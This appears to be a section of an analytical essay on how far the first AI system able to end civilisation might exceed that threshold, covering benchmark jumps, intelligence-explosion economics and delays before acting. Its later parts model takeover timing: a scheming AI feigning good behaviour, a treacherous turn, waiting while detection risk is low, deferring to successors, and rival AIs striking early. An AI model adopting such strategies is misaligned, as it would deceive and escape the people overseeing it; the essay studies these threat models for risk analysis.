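Combining many tests smooths out the jumps in any one of them. ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme example. It is a set of small games without instructions, so the player has to explore each one to work out its rules and goal. According to R&D World, every leading AI system scored below 1 per cent when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 0.5 per cent, although human testers showed that every game was solvable.

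ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent six months later. That is 125 times the best score at launch. On Epoch's index, the two models are about 11 points apart, which is less than a year of progress at the recent pace.

Both measurements can be right. Epoch AI relates its index to each test with an S-shaped curve. Weak models score almost nothing, very strong ones score almost full marks, and in between, a small gain on the index can raise the test score a lot. If the curve is steep, nearly all of the rise in the test score happens within a few index points.

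GPT-6 Astra's result also depended on the software around it. The 62.7 per cent came from ARC Prize's standard set-up, in which the model can keep notes as it plays. With another set-up, which preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and compressed long conversations, the same model scored 99.9 per cent without any new training, at a lower reasoning setting and a lower cost.

GPT-6 Astra would fall just short of a 70 per cent threshold or far exceed it, depending on which software it used. This makes it harder to say what the "first system" past a threshold is. A model safely below the existential level with one set of tools might be well above it with another. Changing tools is also much quicker than changing models, so the step between the two systems might take only days.

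The 2022 essay's argument depends on which scale matters for ending civilisation. An overshoot of two points on a broad index would be a small advance in AI, but it might take a system from almost certain failure to almost certain success at ending civilisation.

### Is there a single scale?

This section has so far treated capability as a single number, but some critics object that AI has nothing like an IQ. A few tests can predict many of a person's abilities because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. But AI systems have acquired abilities in an order that would make no sense for a person. Computers beat the world chess champion long before they could hold a conversation, and language models could write rhyming verse while still miscounting the letters in a word.

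That objection goes too far if it means that AI abilities are unrelated. David Ilić's *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023) analysed the scores of 1,232 language models and found that one factor accounted for 85 per cent of the differences between them. That figure is probably too high, because many models on public leaderboards are variants of one another. Even so, as models have become larger and better trained, they have tended to improve at many things together, which is why an index such as Epoch's is useful.

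But even with a strong correlation across all models, the best ones can differ in important ways. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, while Claude Fable 5.1 has 167 in software engineering. Either model could be the first past a threshold, depending on the subject.

How AI compares with people also depends on the ability measured. An independent 2026 analysis split the data behind such indices into four kinds of ability. It found that AI models had passed every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning, were just reaching skilled generalists at carrying out tasks independently, and were still behind human experts at solving unfamiliar problems. The placement of the human groups was uncertain, and in some runs the dates when models reached them shifted by months or years. Even so, the abilities were too uneven for "slightly above human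 level" to describe them all.

### The last missing capability

If a catastrophe requires several capabilities, a system can cause it only once it has them all. The first system to have them all will be slightly past the level required in the capability that arrives last, but may be far past the levels required in the others.

Suppose a task requires at least 165 points in both mathematics and software. GPT-6 Astra, which scores 170 in mathematics and 164 in software, would fail it despite an overall score of 166. A successor that gained two points in each would pass with seven points to spare in mathematics and one in software.

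A longer delay has a much larger effect. Suppose that ending civilisation requires 100 points in hacking and 100 in strategy, and that the current system has 90 in hacking and 40 in strategy. Developers release a new system every six months, and each release adds 10 points in hacking and 8 in strategy.

| Release | Years from now | Hacking | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current system | 0 | 90 | 40 |
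| 1st | 0.5 | 100 | 48 |
| 4th | 2 | 130 | 72 |
| 7th | 3.5 | 160 | 96 |
| 8th | 4 | 170 | 104 |

Hacking reaches the required level after six months, but strategy takes four years. The first system that could end civilisation is therefore the eighth release. It exceeds the required level by 4 points in strategy and by 70 in hacking, because hacking keeps improving by 20 points a year for the three and a half years before strategy reaches its own required level.

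Progress was steady, and no release gained more than 10 points in any capability. The large overshoot comes entirely from the order in which the capabilities arrived. This exception differs from those the 2022 essay named because it requires neither a sudden jump nor self-improvement.

A single index would also give the wrong date, because the average of the two scores passes 100 at the fourth release, two years before any system meets both requirements. Someone who watched only the average might warn of danger then, see nothing happen for two years and conclude that the threshold was wrong.

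The example assumes that hacking can never make up for weak strategy. If each extra point in hacking could replace a missing point in strategy, a system would need only 200 points in total. The fourth release has 202, so it would pass after two years and overshoot by 2 points. The average would then be an accurate guide, and a single scale would be enough.

Real capabilities probably fall somewhere in between. A system that cannot do something itself can sometimes pay or persuade a person to do it, and a system that hacks well might steal the money. But some skills may be impossible to buy, especially if the system needs the missing skill to use helpers safely. The harder it is to replace one capability with another, the further a system can be past the levels it needs in the other capabilities when it gains the last one.

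An existing model may also gain the last capability through new software. In the example, the seventh release is only 4 points short in strategy. Different software raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. If better memory software added the missing 4 points in the same way, a system that people had already judged unable to end civilisation would become able to do so, and it would have 60 points more in hacking than it needed.

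## How hard is it to make AI more capable, and does that change once AI does the work?

The 2022 essay assumed that greater capability is harder to produce. That could mean that each gain costs more than the last, or that gains come slowly. Progress can stay fast despite rising costs if spending rises fast enough.

This happened with computer chips, where the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly every two years for about half a century. The industry kept up that pace by hiring more researchers. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

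AI companies are expanding much faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that the leading companies' staff grows two- to threefold a year, and that the computing power used to train a model has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. This extra effort has produced a fairly steady gain of about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index.

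One limit on this expansion is that good researchers are scarce and take years to train. If AI did the research, each improvement in AI would also add to the research workforce.

### Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's versions of the question

In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put the question as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If both double, progress continues at the same rate. Bostrom pointed out that once a system contributes more to its own improvement than people do, every gain in capability adds to the effort behind the next gain. Progress then speeds up unless recalcitrance rises at least as fast as that effort.

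In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked what return an AI would get from reinvesting its thinking in better thinking. Field, Douglas and Krueger's *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) summarises his definition of an intelligence explosion as what happens when such investment accelerates its own returns. Neither he nor Bostrom had the measurements to say whether this would happen. Economists have since turned the question into a number they can try to estimate.

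### Returns to research effort

The number is r, the returns to research effort. It concerns AI software in a broad sense, meaning the algorithms, data, code and working methods that make AI better on the same chips. Suppose that the level of this software, A, grows as a power of all the research anyone has done so far, R:

A = R^r

Doubling the total amount of research multiplies the software level by about 2.8 if r = 1.5, and by about 1.6 if r = 0.7.

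Now suppose that AI does all the research. If A measures efficiency, then each time it doubles, a developer can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. In suitable units, the growth rate follows in three steps:

1. Research accumulates at the rate dR/dt = A.
2. Software therefore improves at the rate dA/dt = r × R^(r−1) × A.
3. Since R = A^(1/r), the growth rate (dA/dt) ÷ A equals r × A^(1−1/r).

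If r is 1.5, the exponent 1 − 1/r is 1/3. Each doubling of the software level then raises the growth rate by 26 per cent, so the next doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the last. If r is 0.7, the exponent is about −0.43, and each doubling takes 1.35 times as long. The table starts from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for the efficiency of AI training.

| Doubling of the software level | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
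|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 2nd | 6.1 months | 4.5 months | 3.6 months |
| 5th | 15 months | 4.5 months | 1.8 months |
| 10th | 65 months | 4.5 months | 0.6 months |
| All ten together | 20 years | 3.75 years | 20 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient, which takes 20 months in one case and 20 years in another.

Even when r is 1.5, each gain is harder to achieve than the last. Every doubling takes 59 per cent more research than the one before, but the AI workforce has grown by 100 per cent in the meantime. The 2022 essay's premise can therefore be true at every step while progress accelerates.

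Authors define r differently, so their figures need care when compared. Many use two quantities instead of one. The first, λ, measures how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at the same time, and the second, β, measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Then r is λ/β, and the growth rate varies as A^(λ−β). The simpler formula above is the case where λ is 1. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses r for 1 + λ − β, so an r of 1.5 in the table is about 1.33 in that paper's notation. In both versions, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below.

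### Tenfold in a year and a half

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three areas of AI research, and their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) works out what such values would mean if AI took over all the research. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

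They averaged the estimates and got λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of the software level would then take 76 per cent as long as the last. After about eight and a half doublings, the growth rate would be ten times as high, and developers would make a year's worth of progress at today's rate in about five weeks. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, reaching that point would take about 17 months.

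The result depends heavily on its inputs. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. Cunningham and colleagues also use a slower starting pace, in which software efficiency triples each year and so doubles every 7.6 months. With both changes, the speed-up takes a little over three years.

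The estimates of r are uncertain. Two of Ho and Whitfill's three 90 per cent intervals include values below 1, while the third, for language models, runs from 1.07 to 3.21. They measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in each area, which misses useful work in neighbouring fields. Their data also come from years when computing power grew very quickly, so some of the progress they credited to better software may have been possible only because of better hardware. If so, r would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would make r higher.

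### Chips, data and time

Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could slow AI-run research: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a long time. The value of r covers only diminishing returns, and the 17-month calculation assumes that the other three don't slow the research.

Computing power is probably the most important of them. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and better software does not make more chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how easily AI companies can replace computing power with researchers, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The answer depended on how large experiments need to be. If small experiments are enough, companies can make up for a lack of chips by adding researchers.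 If experiments have to grow along with the largest models, they can't, and millions of AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. More efficient algorithms would not solve this. Each experiment would need less computing power, but companies could also train larger models, which would need larger experiments.

Nobody knows which assumption is right. Researchers already use very small models to predict how large ones will behave, and they might get better at it. But some methods have advantages only at a large scale, so small tests would miss them.

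Data may be less of a constraint on AI research than on other subjects. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. But in mathematics and programming, AI systems can produce their own training material, because a computer can check whether an answer is correct. An AI researcher can likewise change a training method, run it and see whether the result is better, without having to wait for cells to grow as a biologist does.

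Tasks that AI can't do may limit how much it speeds up research. If AI did 90 per cent of the work instantly and people did the remaining 10 per cent at their old speed, research would be only ten times as fast. To speed it up further, AI would have to keep taking over more of the remaining work. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) found that such bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In the paper's simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors.

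Nobody expects literally infinite growth, and Ord explains why even the equations may not produce it. He calls the time an AI needs to build its successor the generation time. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who double the speed of computers in two years. Because they run on those computers, they need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and their speed becomes infinite after four years. Speed becomes infinite only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it never becomes infinite. Training a leading model currently takes three months or more, and Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could keep reducing the generation time indefinitely.

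### The sceptics

The AI researcher François Chollet rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay. He argued that science already improves itself, since scientists use their discoveries to make better instruments and methods, yet it has advanced at a roughly constant rate while the number of scientists grew exponentially. In a 2024 paper, *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argued that research productivity has fallen in many fields, that a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process, and that growth eventually meets physical limits. He concluded that a claim as extraordinary as an intelligence explosion needs much stronger evidence than its supporters have offered.

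The calculations with r already account for part of this, because they assume that ideas become harder to find. Scientific progress has not accelerated explosively, since better science does not quickly produce more scientists, but better AI would quickly produce more AI researchers. Chollet and Thorstad have a stronger case about bottlenecks, where the evidence is thin on both sides, and about how long r could stay above 1. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because computation has physical limits.

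AI researchers are divided. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 doubted, for technical reasons, that growth would be explosive. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and knowing which ideas are worth pursuing, and often expected choosing ideas to be harder for AI. People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers had seen the latest systems but also had a financial interest in their success. The sample was not random, and only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part.

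### Has self-sustaining acceleration begun?

AI already does much of the work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote their own code until 2023, then used chatbots for short pieces, and since 2025 have had AI agents that can write and edit whole files. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of Anthropic's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80 per cent in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent.

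These are Anthropic's own figures, and they measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the work goes. The company reported in September 2026 that AI had not yet led to a sustained doubling of the company's pace of work. Current systems also have clear weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra, for example, fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can complete in hours or days.

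Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how close AI is to a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without any more people or chips. They multiply three quantities, and progress accelerates if the result is above 1:

- **Software progress for each unit of growth in research effort.** This is roughly the same quantity as r. They set it at 1, because software efficiency and research effort both seem to triple each year.
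- **Extra research effort for each point of capability.** This is the unknown.
- **Points of capability for each unit of software progress.** They measure capability on Epoch AI's index and put this at 6.5.

The unknown therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index would have to raise research effort by more than about 15 per cent.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. At the start of that period, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. More recently, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point; reaching 15 per cent a point would have required more than a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold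 figure is very likely too high, and conclude that the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining.

The gap between 9 and 15 makes that conclusion look more secure than it is. If r is 1.4, close to the average Chan and colleagues used, the required gain falls from 15 to 11 per cent. The 9 per cent is also an average over 16 points, which could hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each of those points would have brought a gain of 19 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising. In a note published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, two of them called the calculation a loose first draft and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

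Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to the usual assumption that AI researchers are interchangeable. It implies that enough first-year computer science students could together do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible, so he separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given number of chips. His model has a separate r for each, and both must be above 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, developers must spread the same limited workforce over more tasks.

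He estimates r for capability from the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. If long research tasks are distributed like those in METR's tests, AI takes over about 60 per cent of the remaining human work each time that length doubles. This gives an r of 3.45, far above the threshold for an explosion. The r for efficiency is much closer to the threshold, at 1.07, because efficiency has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year while research effort grew about 2.4-fold.

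Both estimates are very uncertain. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from ranges he considered plausible, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. Efficiency was the weaker condition in 80 per cent of the combinations, so a system that can do nearly every research task may still not set off an explosion if it remains expensive to run.

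The best current estimates put AI fairly close to the point of self-sustaining acceleration, but none is precise enough to show whether AI will have passed that point in a year or two.

### The uranium pile

A commenter on the 2022 essay used this kind of feedback to argue that the overshoot would be large, comparing AI to a uranium pile, an early type of nuclear reactor. The reaction in a pile either dies out or runs away, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's fission comparison, so the first pile that can give off a lethal dose can give off many times that dose.

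The comparison works only if AI reaches the self-sustaining level before the existential level. The self-sustaining level is the capability at which AI-run research begins to accelerate without more people or chips. The commenter thought that an AI about as good as a smart AI expert could improve itself, and that destroying humanity would take a more capable one. If so, progress would already be accelerating when the first system passed the existential level.

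If AI reaches the existential level before any explosion in capability begins, the comparison with a uranium pile is irrelevant. Developers reach that level by ordinary steps and civilisation ends before the explosion, so the overshoot is as small as the 2022 essay's argument implies.

It is reasonable to expect the commenter's order because AI research happens mostly on computers, has clear measures of success and is the work that AI companies know best. These companies also stand to gain a great deal from automating it. However, nobody has measured the existential level, and it could fall below the self-sustaining level if people gave AI systems control of weapons or infrastructure early.

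Even in the commenter's order, the overshoot might be small, because acceleration takes time to build up. The figures from Cunningham and colleagues allow a rough calculation. Each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to Epoch AI's index, and a yearly tripling adds about 7. Suppose r is 1.5, the number of chips is fixed and developers finish a new system every three months. The average overshoot is half a step, as with the fairground measurements.

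| Distance from the self-sustaining level up to the existential level | Speed of software progress when AI reaches the existential level | Average overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | Same as today | 0.9 points |
| 13.5 points | Twice as fast | 1.8 points |
| 45 points | Ten times as fast | 9 points |

An overshoot of 9 points equals almost eight months of progress at the current pace. But it requires the existential level to be 45 points above the self-sustaining level, which is more than the rise from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. If the two levels are close together, progress will have hardly accelerated by the time AI passes the existential level.

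The size of the overshoot depends as much on the time between new systems as on the speed of progress. If progress becomes ten times as fast but developers also finish a new system every nine days instead of every three months, each step is no larger than today, and the average overshoot falls back to 0.9 points. Fast progress in small steps produces a large overshoot only if the first system past the threshold keeps improving before it acts.

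The calculation starts from today's pace, so its result could be too low. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI matched expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could do the work of at least two million of them. Progress might speed up immediately if that workforce became available all at once, but the workforce is more likely to arrive gradually, since AI is taking over research a few tasks at a time.

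Real uranium piles also grew in power more slowly than the comparison suggests. Enrico Fermi's team built the first self-sustaining one in Chicago in 1942. Each generation of neutrons was only about 0.06 per cent larger than the last, the power doubled roughly every two minutes, and the team shut the pile down at half a watt. They had time to stop it because a small share of the neutrons appeared several seconds late, which lengthened the average generation. An AI developer who had just passed the self-sustaining level might also have time to stop, but would have to notice that they had passed it and want to stop.

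### If self-improvement stalls

The 2022 essay's author replied that self-improvement does not have to run away, because an AI might improve itself enough to wipe out humanity and then get no further.

Cunningham and colleagues describe how such a stall could happen. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using 50 units of computing power, and that AI researchers can improve only one. Making it ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, but making it 100 times as efficient cuts the total only to 50.5. Progress speeds up for a while, but overall efficiency never quite doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and consider it likely, because AI will probably be better at some parts of the work than at others.

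On the figures above, a spurt that at most doubles efficiency can add no more than 4.5 points to the index. If it began 3 points below the existential level, it would carry AI at most 1.5 points past that level. If it began 10 points below, AI would still fall short of the level, and developers would cover the rest in ordinary steps. But some algorithms have improved a thousandfold or more, and a thousandfold gain in overall efficiency would add about 45 points.

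A stall in self-improvement limits the overshoot only if it comes before or soon after the existential level, the capability needed to end civilisation. A stall soon after that level would be a coincidence, because the limits on self-improvement come from chips, data and algorithms, while the existential level depends on how vulnerable civilisation is. The essay is right that this could happen, but its argument gives no reason to expect it.

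The acceleration might also affect only some capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely in the near term for skills that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, than for messier ones. This could make the problem of the last missing capability much worse. In the earlier example of hacking and strategy, hacking improved by 20 points a year and ended 70 points above the required level. If self-improvement made hacking advance ten times as fast but did not speed up strategy, the first system able to end civilisation would still arrive after four years and exceed the required level of strategy by 4 points. It would exceed the required level of hacking by 790 points, unless hacking reached some natural limit.

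## Would the first system able to end civilisation act at once?

The first system past the existential level might not end civilisation, or even begin to, as soon as it is able. The 2022 essay's argument allows for no such delay, which could add more to the overshoot than the steps between models do.

One commenter on the essay wrote that the catastrophe might take a long time to carry out, or that the AI might wait until it was more likely to succeed.

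### Growth during an attack

According to the commenter, the essay's argument works only if AI improves slowly compared with the time it would need to destroy the world. Suppose an AI could do that in a year. After a day of self-improvement it might need only a week, and after another day only an hour. The AI that finished the attack would then be much more capable than the essay predicts.

Those figures assume extremely fast self-improvement. Progress of about 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index would add 7.5 points during a six-month attack. The steps between models produce an average overshoot of less than 2 points. Progress ten times as fast would add 75 points over the same six months.

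However, a more capable AI would probably finish sooner. Suppose that an attack would take a year at the AI's starting capability, and that every 5 points it gains doubles the speed of the remaining work. If it gains g points a year, its total gain by the end of the attack is:

points gained = 5 × log₂(1 + 0.139 × g)

If the AI improves by 15 points a year, the attack takes about six and a half months and the AI gains 8 points in that time. At 150 points a year, the attack takes about eight weeks and the AI gains 22 points. Progress is ten times as fast, but the overshoot is less than three times as large. The 5-point figure is invented, though the overshoot would grow more slowly than the pace of progress with any other figure too.

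These gains matter only if they reach the attacking AI. A model's abilities change little after training ends, except through better software. If the developer trains a stronger model during the attack, that model may help the defenders. The attack might also halt progress by disrupting the electricity, chips and staff that training needs. The commenter's objection is therefore most convincing for an AI that can improve itself while it attacks.

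Even for such an AI, growth in capability during an attack is a poor reason to worry less about barely capable systems. If the attack would have succeeded without that growth, a barely capable system was enough to start it. An AI that expected to improve might even start before it was capable of finishing. If only the final stage, six months away, needed the full capability required for the attack, the AI could begin 7.5 points below that level.

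### Waiting for better odds

The commenter illustrates deliberate waiting with a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It believes it has a 99 per cent chance of taking over the world and a 1 per cent chance that people will catch and destroy it. It waits because another week of self-improvement would reduce the chance of failure to 0.0001 per cent.

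The example leaves out the risk of waiting. During that week, people might discover the AI's intentions or replace it with a newer model. Waiting raises the AI's chance of success by about one percentage point, so waiting is worthwhile only if the risk for the week is below about 1 per cent. That limit is fairly high, since a risk of 1 per cent a week compounds to about 41 per cent over a year.

We can turn this comparison into a general rule. Let p(t) be the chance of success if the AI acts after t months, and let h be the monthly risk that it loses its opportunity while it waits. The chance that it still has the opportunity after t months is e^(−ht), so its overall chance of success is:

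V(t) = e^(−ht) × p(t)

The rate of change of V is e^(−ht) × (p′ − hp), where p′ is the rate at which p rises. Waiting a little longer therefore helps as long as:

p′ ÷ p > h

In other words, the AI waits while the proportional rise in its chance of success exceeds the risk of losing its opportunity.

Suppose the chance of success starts at 50 per cent and rises by five percentage points a month. The proportional rise is 10 per cent a month at first, but it shrinks as the chance of success grows. If the monthly risk is 8 per cent, the proportional rise falls to that level when the chance of success reaches 62.5 per cent, so the AI acts after two and a half months. If the risk is 2 per cent, the AI waits until success is practically certain.

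| Monthly risk | AI acts after | Chance of success at that point | Overall chance, including the risk of waiting | Capability gained at 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 0 months | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 8% | 2.5 months | 62.5% | 51% | 3.1 points |
| 6% | 6.7 months | 83% | 56% | 8.3 points |
| 2% | 10 months | 100% | 82% | 12.5 points |

The last column assumes that the waiting AI, or a successor with the same goals, improves as fast as the best models do. If the risk is low, waiting can then add several times as much to the overshoot as ordinary steps between models do.

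Close supervision makes the AI act sooner but makes it less likely to succeed. When the monthly risk rises from 2 to 8 per cent, the overall chance of success falls from 82 to 51 per cent. There is also a 31 per cent chance that the AI acts and fails.

Assuming a steady rise of five percentage points a month probably exaggerates how long an AI would wait, because the last improvements are usually the hardest. If its chance of failure halved every month instead, an AI facing a 2 per cent risk would act after about four months, with a 97 per cent chance of success. It would have gained about 5 points rather than 12.5.

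Faster progress does not necessarily mean a larger overshoot from waiting. If AI improved twice as fast, the chance of success would rise by ten percentage points a month, but developers might also replace their models twice as often. In the 8 per cent case, the risk would then be 16 per cent, and the AI would act after five weeks instead of ten. It would still have gained about 3 points.

The AI might also be impatient. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, describes an AI that cares only about how many gold coins it gets in the next six months. If it would need at least a year to escape human control, it has no reason to prepare an escape. A milder preference for early results works like extra risk in the formula. An AI that faces a 2 per cent risk each month and values success 6 per cent less for each month of delay behaves like a patient AI that faces an 8 per cent monthly risk.

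### Why attack at all?

The rule for waiting assumes that the AI intends to attack eventually. An AI able to end civilisation might prefer to continue cooperating with people. Sotala (2024), in *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI*, the Polish version of a chapter on AI catastrophes, uses a simple model of that choice from Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*. If P is the chance of success and U is how much the AI values each outcome, it attacks when:

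P × U(success) + (1 − P) × U(failure) > U(cooperation)

Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to the AI and a failed one is worth 0. If cooperation is worth 20, the AI does better by attacking only when its chance of success is above 20 per cent. That threshold rises to 90 per cent if cooperation is worth 90. An AI that expects people to destroy it even if it cooperates may attack at very low odds, because cooperation is worth almost nothing to it.

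Carlsmith shows how much an AI's goals matter with the example of an AI that could make a dozen paperclips now, or 10^70 if it helped to take over the world. If it values every additional paperclip equally, even a tiny chance of a takeover is worth pursuing. If it only wants at least one paperclip, a takeover adds almost nothing to the dozen it can already make. He makes a similar point about people, many of whom would benefit from a billion dollars but do not try to start a billion-dollar company, because gaining power takes effort and the attempt may fail.

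Two equally capable AI systems could therefore act years apart, or one might never act. This weakens the essay's first premise, since the first system able to end civilisation might not aim to harm anyone.

Nobody knows how common dangerous goals would be. In 2023 Carlsmith put the probability at about 25 per cent that an AI would behave well in training as a way to gain power later, which he calls scheming. His estimate is for a goal-directed AI somewhat above human level that understands its own situation and is trained with standard methods.

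As a rough illustration, suppose each new record-setting model has an independent one-in-four chance of seeking power in this way. On average, three harmless models would then pass the existential level before the first dangerous one did. The steps in Epoch's table average about 2 points, so this would add about 6 points to the overshoot. But developers train their models in similar ways, so most models might share the same tendency, and the delay could then be zero or very long. The harmless models could also help people strengthen their defences, which would raise the existential level.

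### The treacherous turn

An AI with goals that conflict with ours has a reason to cooperate while it is weak, since people would stop it if it attacked. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book, calls the moment it stops cooperating the "treacherous turn". Bostrom imagines years in which better software makes driverless cars and military robots safer, until people conclude that smarter AI is safer. A more advanced system then behaves well in every test because it is still too weak to do anything else, and attacks once its developers release it.

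If AI systems behave like this, the one that ends civilisation may be far above the existential level. An AI that had just reached that level, with a low chance of success, would wait until people could no longer resist.

An AI could turn against people without a long-standing plan to do so. Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful, so it is. Later it becomes capable enough to work out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more completely. Its goal has not changed, and it did not intend to harm anyone until it found this method. It turns against people when it makes that discovery, which could be well after it passes the existential level.

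Some critics think Bostrom's story fits today's language models badly, because the models seem to do what people ask without any hidden strategy. Good behaviour is no evidence for a treacherous turn and only weak evidence against one, since an AI that was waiting to act would also behave well. Carlsmith gives several reasons why scheming might not be worthwhile for an AI. For example, training might change its goals even if it behaves well, or a takeover might be unlikely to succeed.

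An AI might also wait because it still needs people. Sotala notes that an attack on the economy would endanger the AI's supply of electricity and other resources. This reason to wait weakens as automation makes AI less dependent on human workers, or if the AI could rebuild what it destroyed.

### Successors and rivals

Developers regularly replace their models, which could push an AI to act early. It may lose its only opportunity if its successor will have different goals. An AI whose successor will share its goals loses much less, and Bostrom suggests that it might be indifferent to its own destruction, because another system would keep pursuing what it wanted.

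Carlsmith imagines a series of future OpenAI models in which GPT-6 cannot escape human control but GPT-8, two years later, can. GPT-6 has a reason to wait for GPT-8 only if GPT-8 will have similar goals. Their goals might be similar because OpenAI trains both models in similar ways. GPT-6 might also influence the goals of later models, but Carlsmith questions whether it would have the knowledge or the opportunity to do so.

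The same reasoning applies to a model that has already passed the existential level. If it could count on its successors to share its goals, it might leave the attack to one that arrives two years later. At 15 points a year, that wait would add 30 points to the overshoot, much more than any delay in the table above.

Rival AIs make long delays less likely. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, considers two AI systems that could each take over the world if they prepared long enough. The longer either one prepares, the more likely the other is to move first. Each should therefore act when its overall chance of success is highest, even if that chance is slim.

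The rule for waiting gives the same result. Suppose the AI that faced a 2 per cent monthly risk from people also has three rivals, each with a 3 per cent chance of moving first in any month. The total risk is then 11 per cent a month. The AI would act when its chance of success was about 45 per cent, a month before that chance reached 50 per cent. Without the rivals, it would have waited ten months for near-certain success.

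With enough rivals, AI systems might attack even when they are very likely to fail. In a scenario Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many developers build AI systems of moderate ability, and each system suspects that a more capable rival exists. The systems attack despite poor odds because they expect worse odds later, and they do enormous damage before people contain them. Sotala counts an event as catastrophic if it kills at least ten million people. Such attacks might leave institutions too weak to deal with the next dangerous system, which would lower the existential level.

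Rivalry can also make an attack less attractive. Carlsmith imagines a model at a second-tier company that foresees a general AI uprising in a few years. If many stronger systems with different goals would compete for power afterwards, the model might get little or none, so it would have less reason to prepare for the uprising, unless the AI systems could agree in advance to share power.

How long a hostile AI would wait therefore depends heavily on how many companies are at the frontier. Several are now close together, which makes early action and a small overshoot more likely. A long wait would be more likely if a single developer had a long lead and its successive models shared the same goals.

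### When no AI chooses the moment

An AI can also cause a catastrophe by accident, without choosing when to act. Sotala mentions the American trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 2012 because of a fault in its trading software.

Even if no system deliberately waits, an accident may come long after AI passes the existential level. Suppose that once systems can end civilisation by accident, there is a 5 per cent chance each month that one does. The average wait would then be 20 months, twice the longest delay in the table for deliberate waiting, and AI would gain 25 points in that time.

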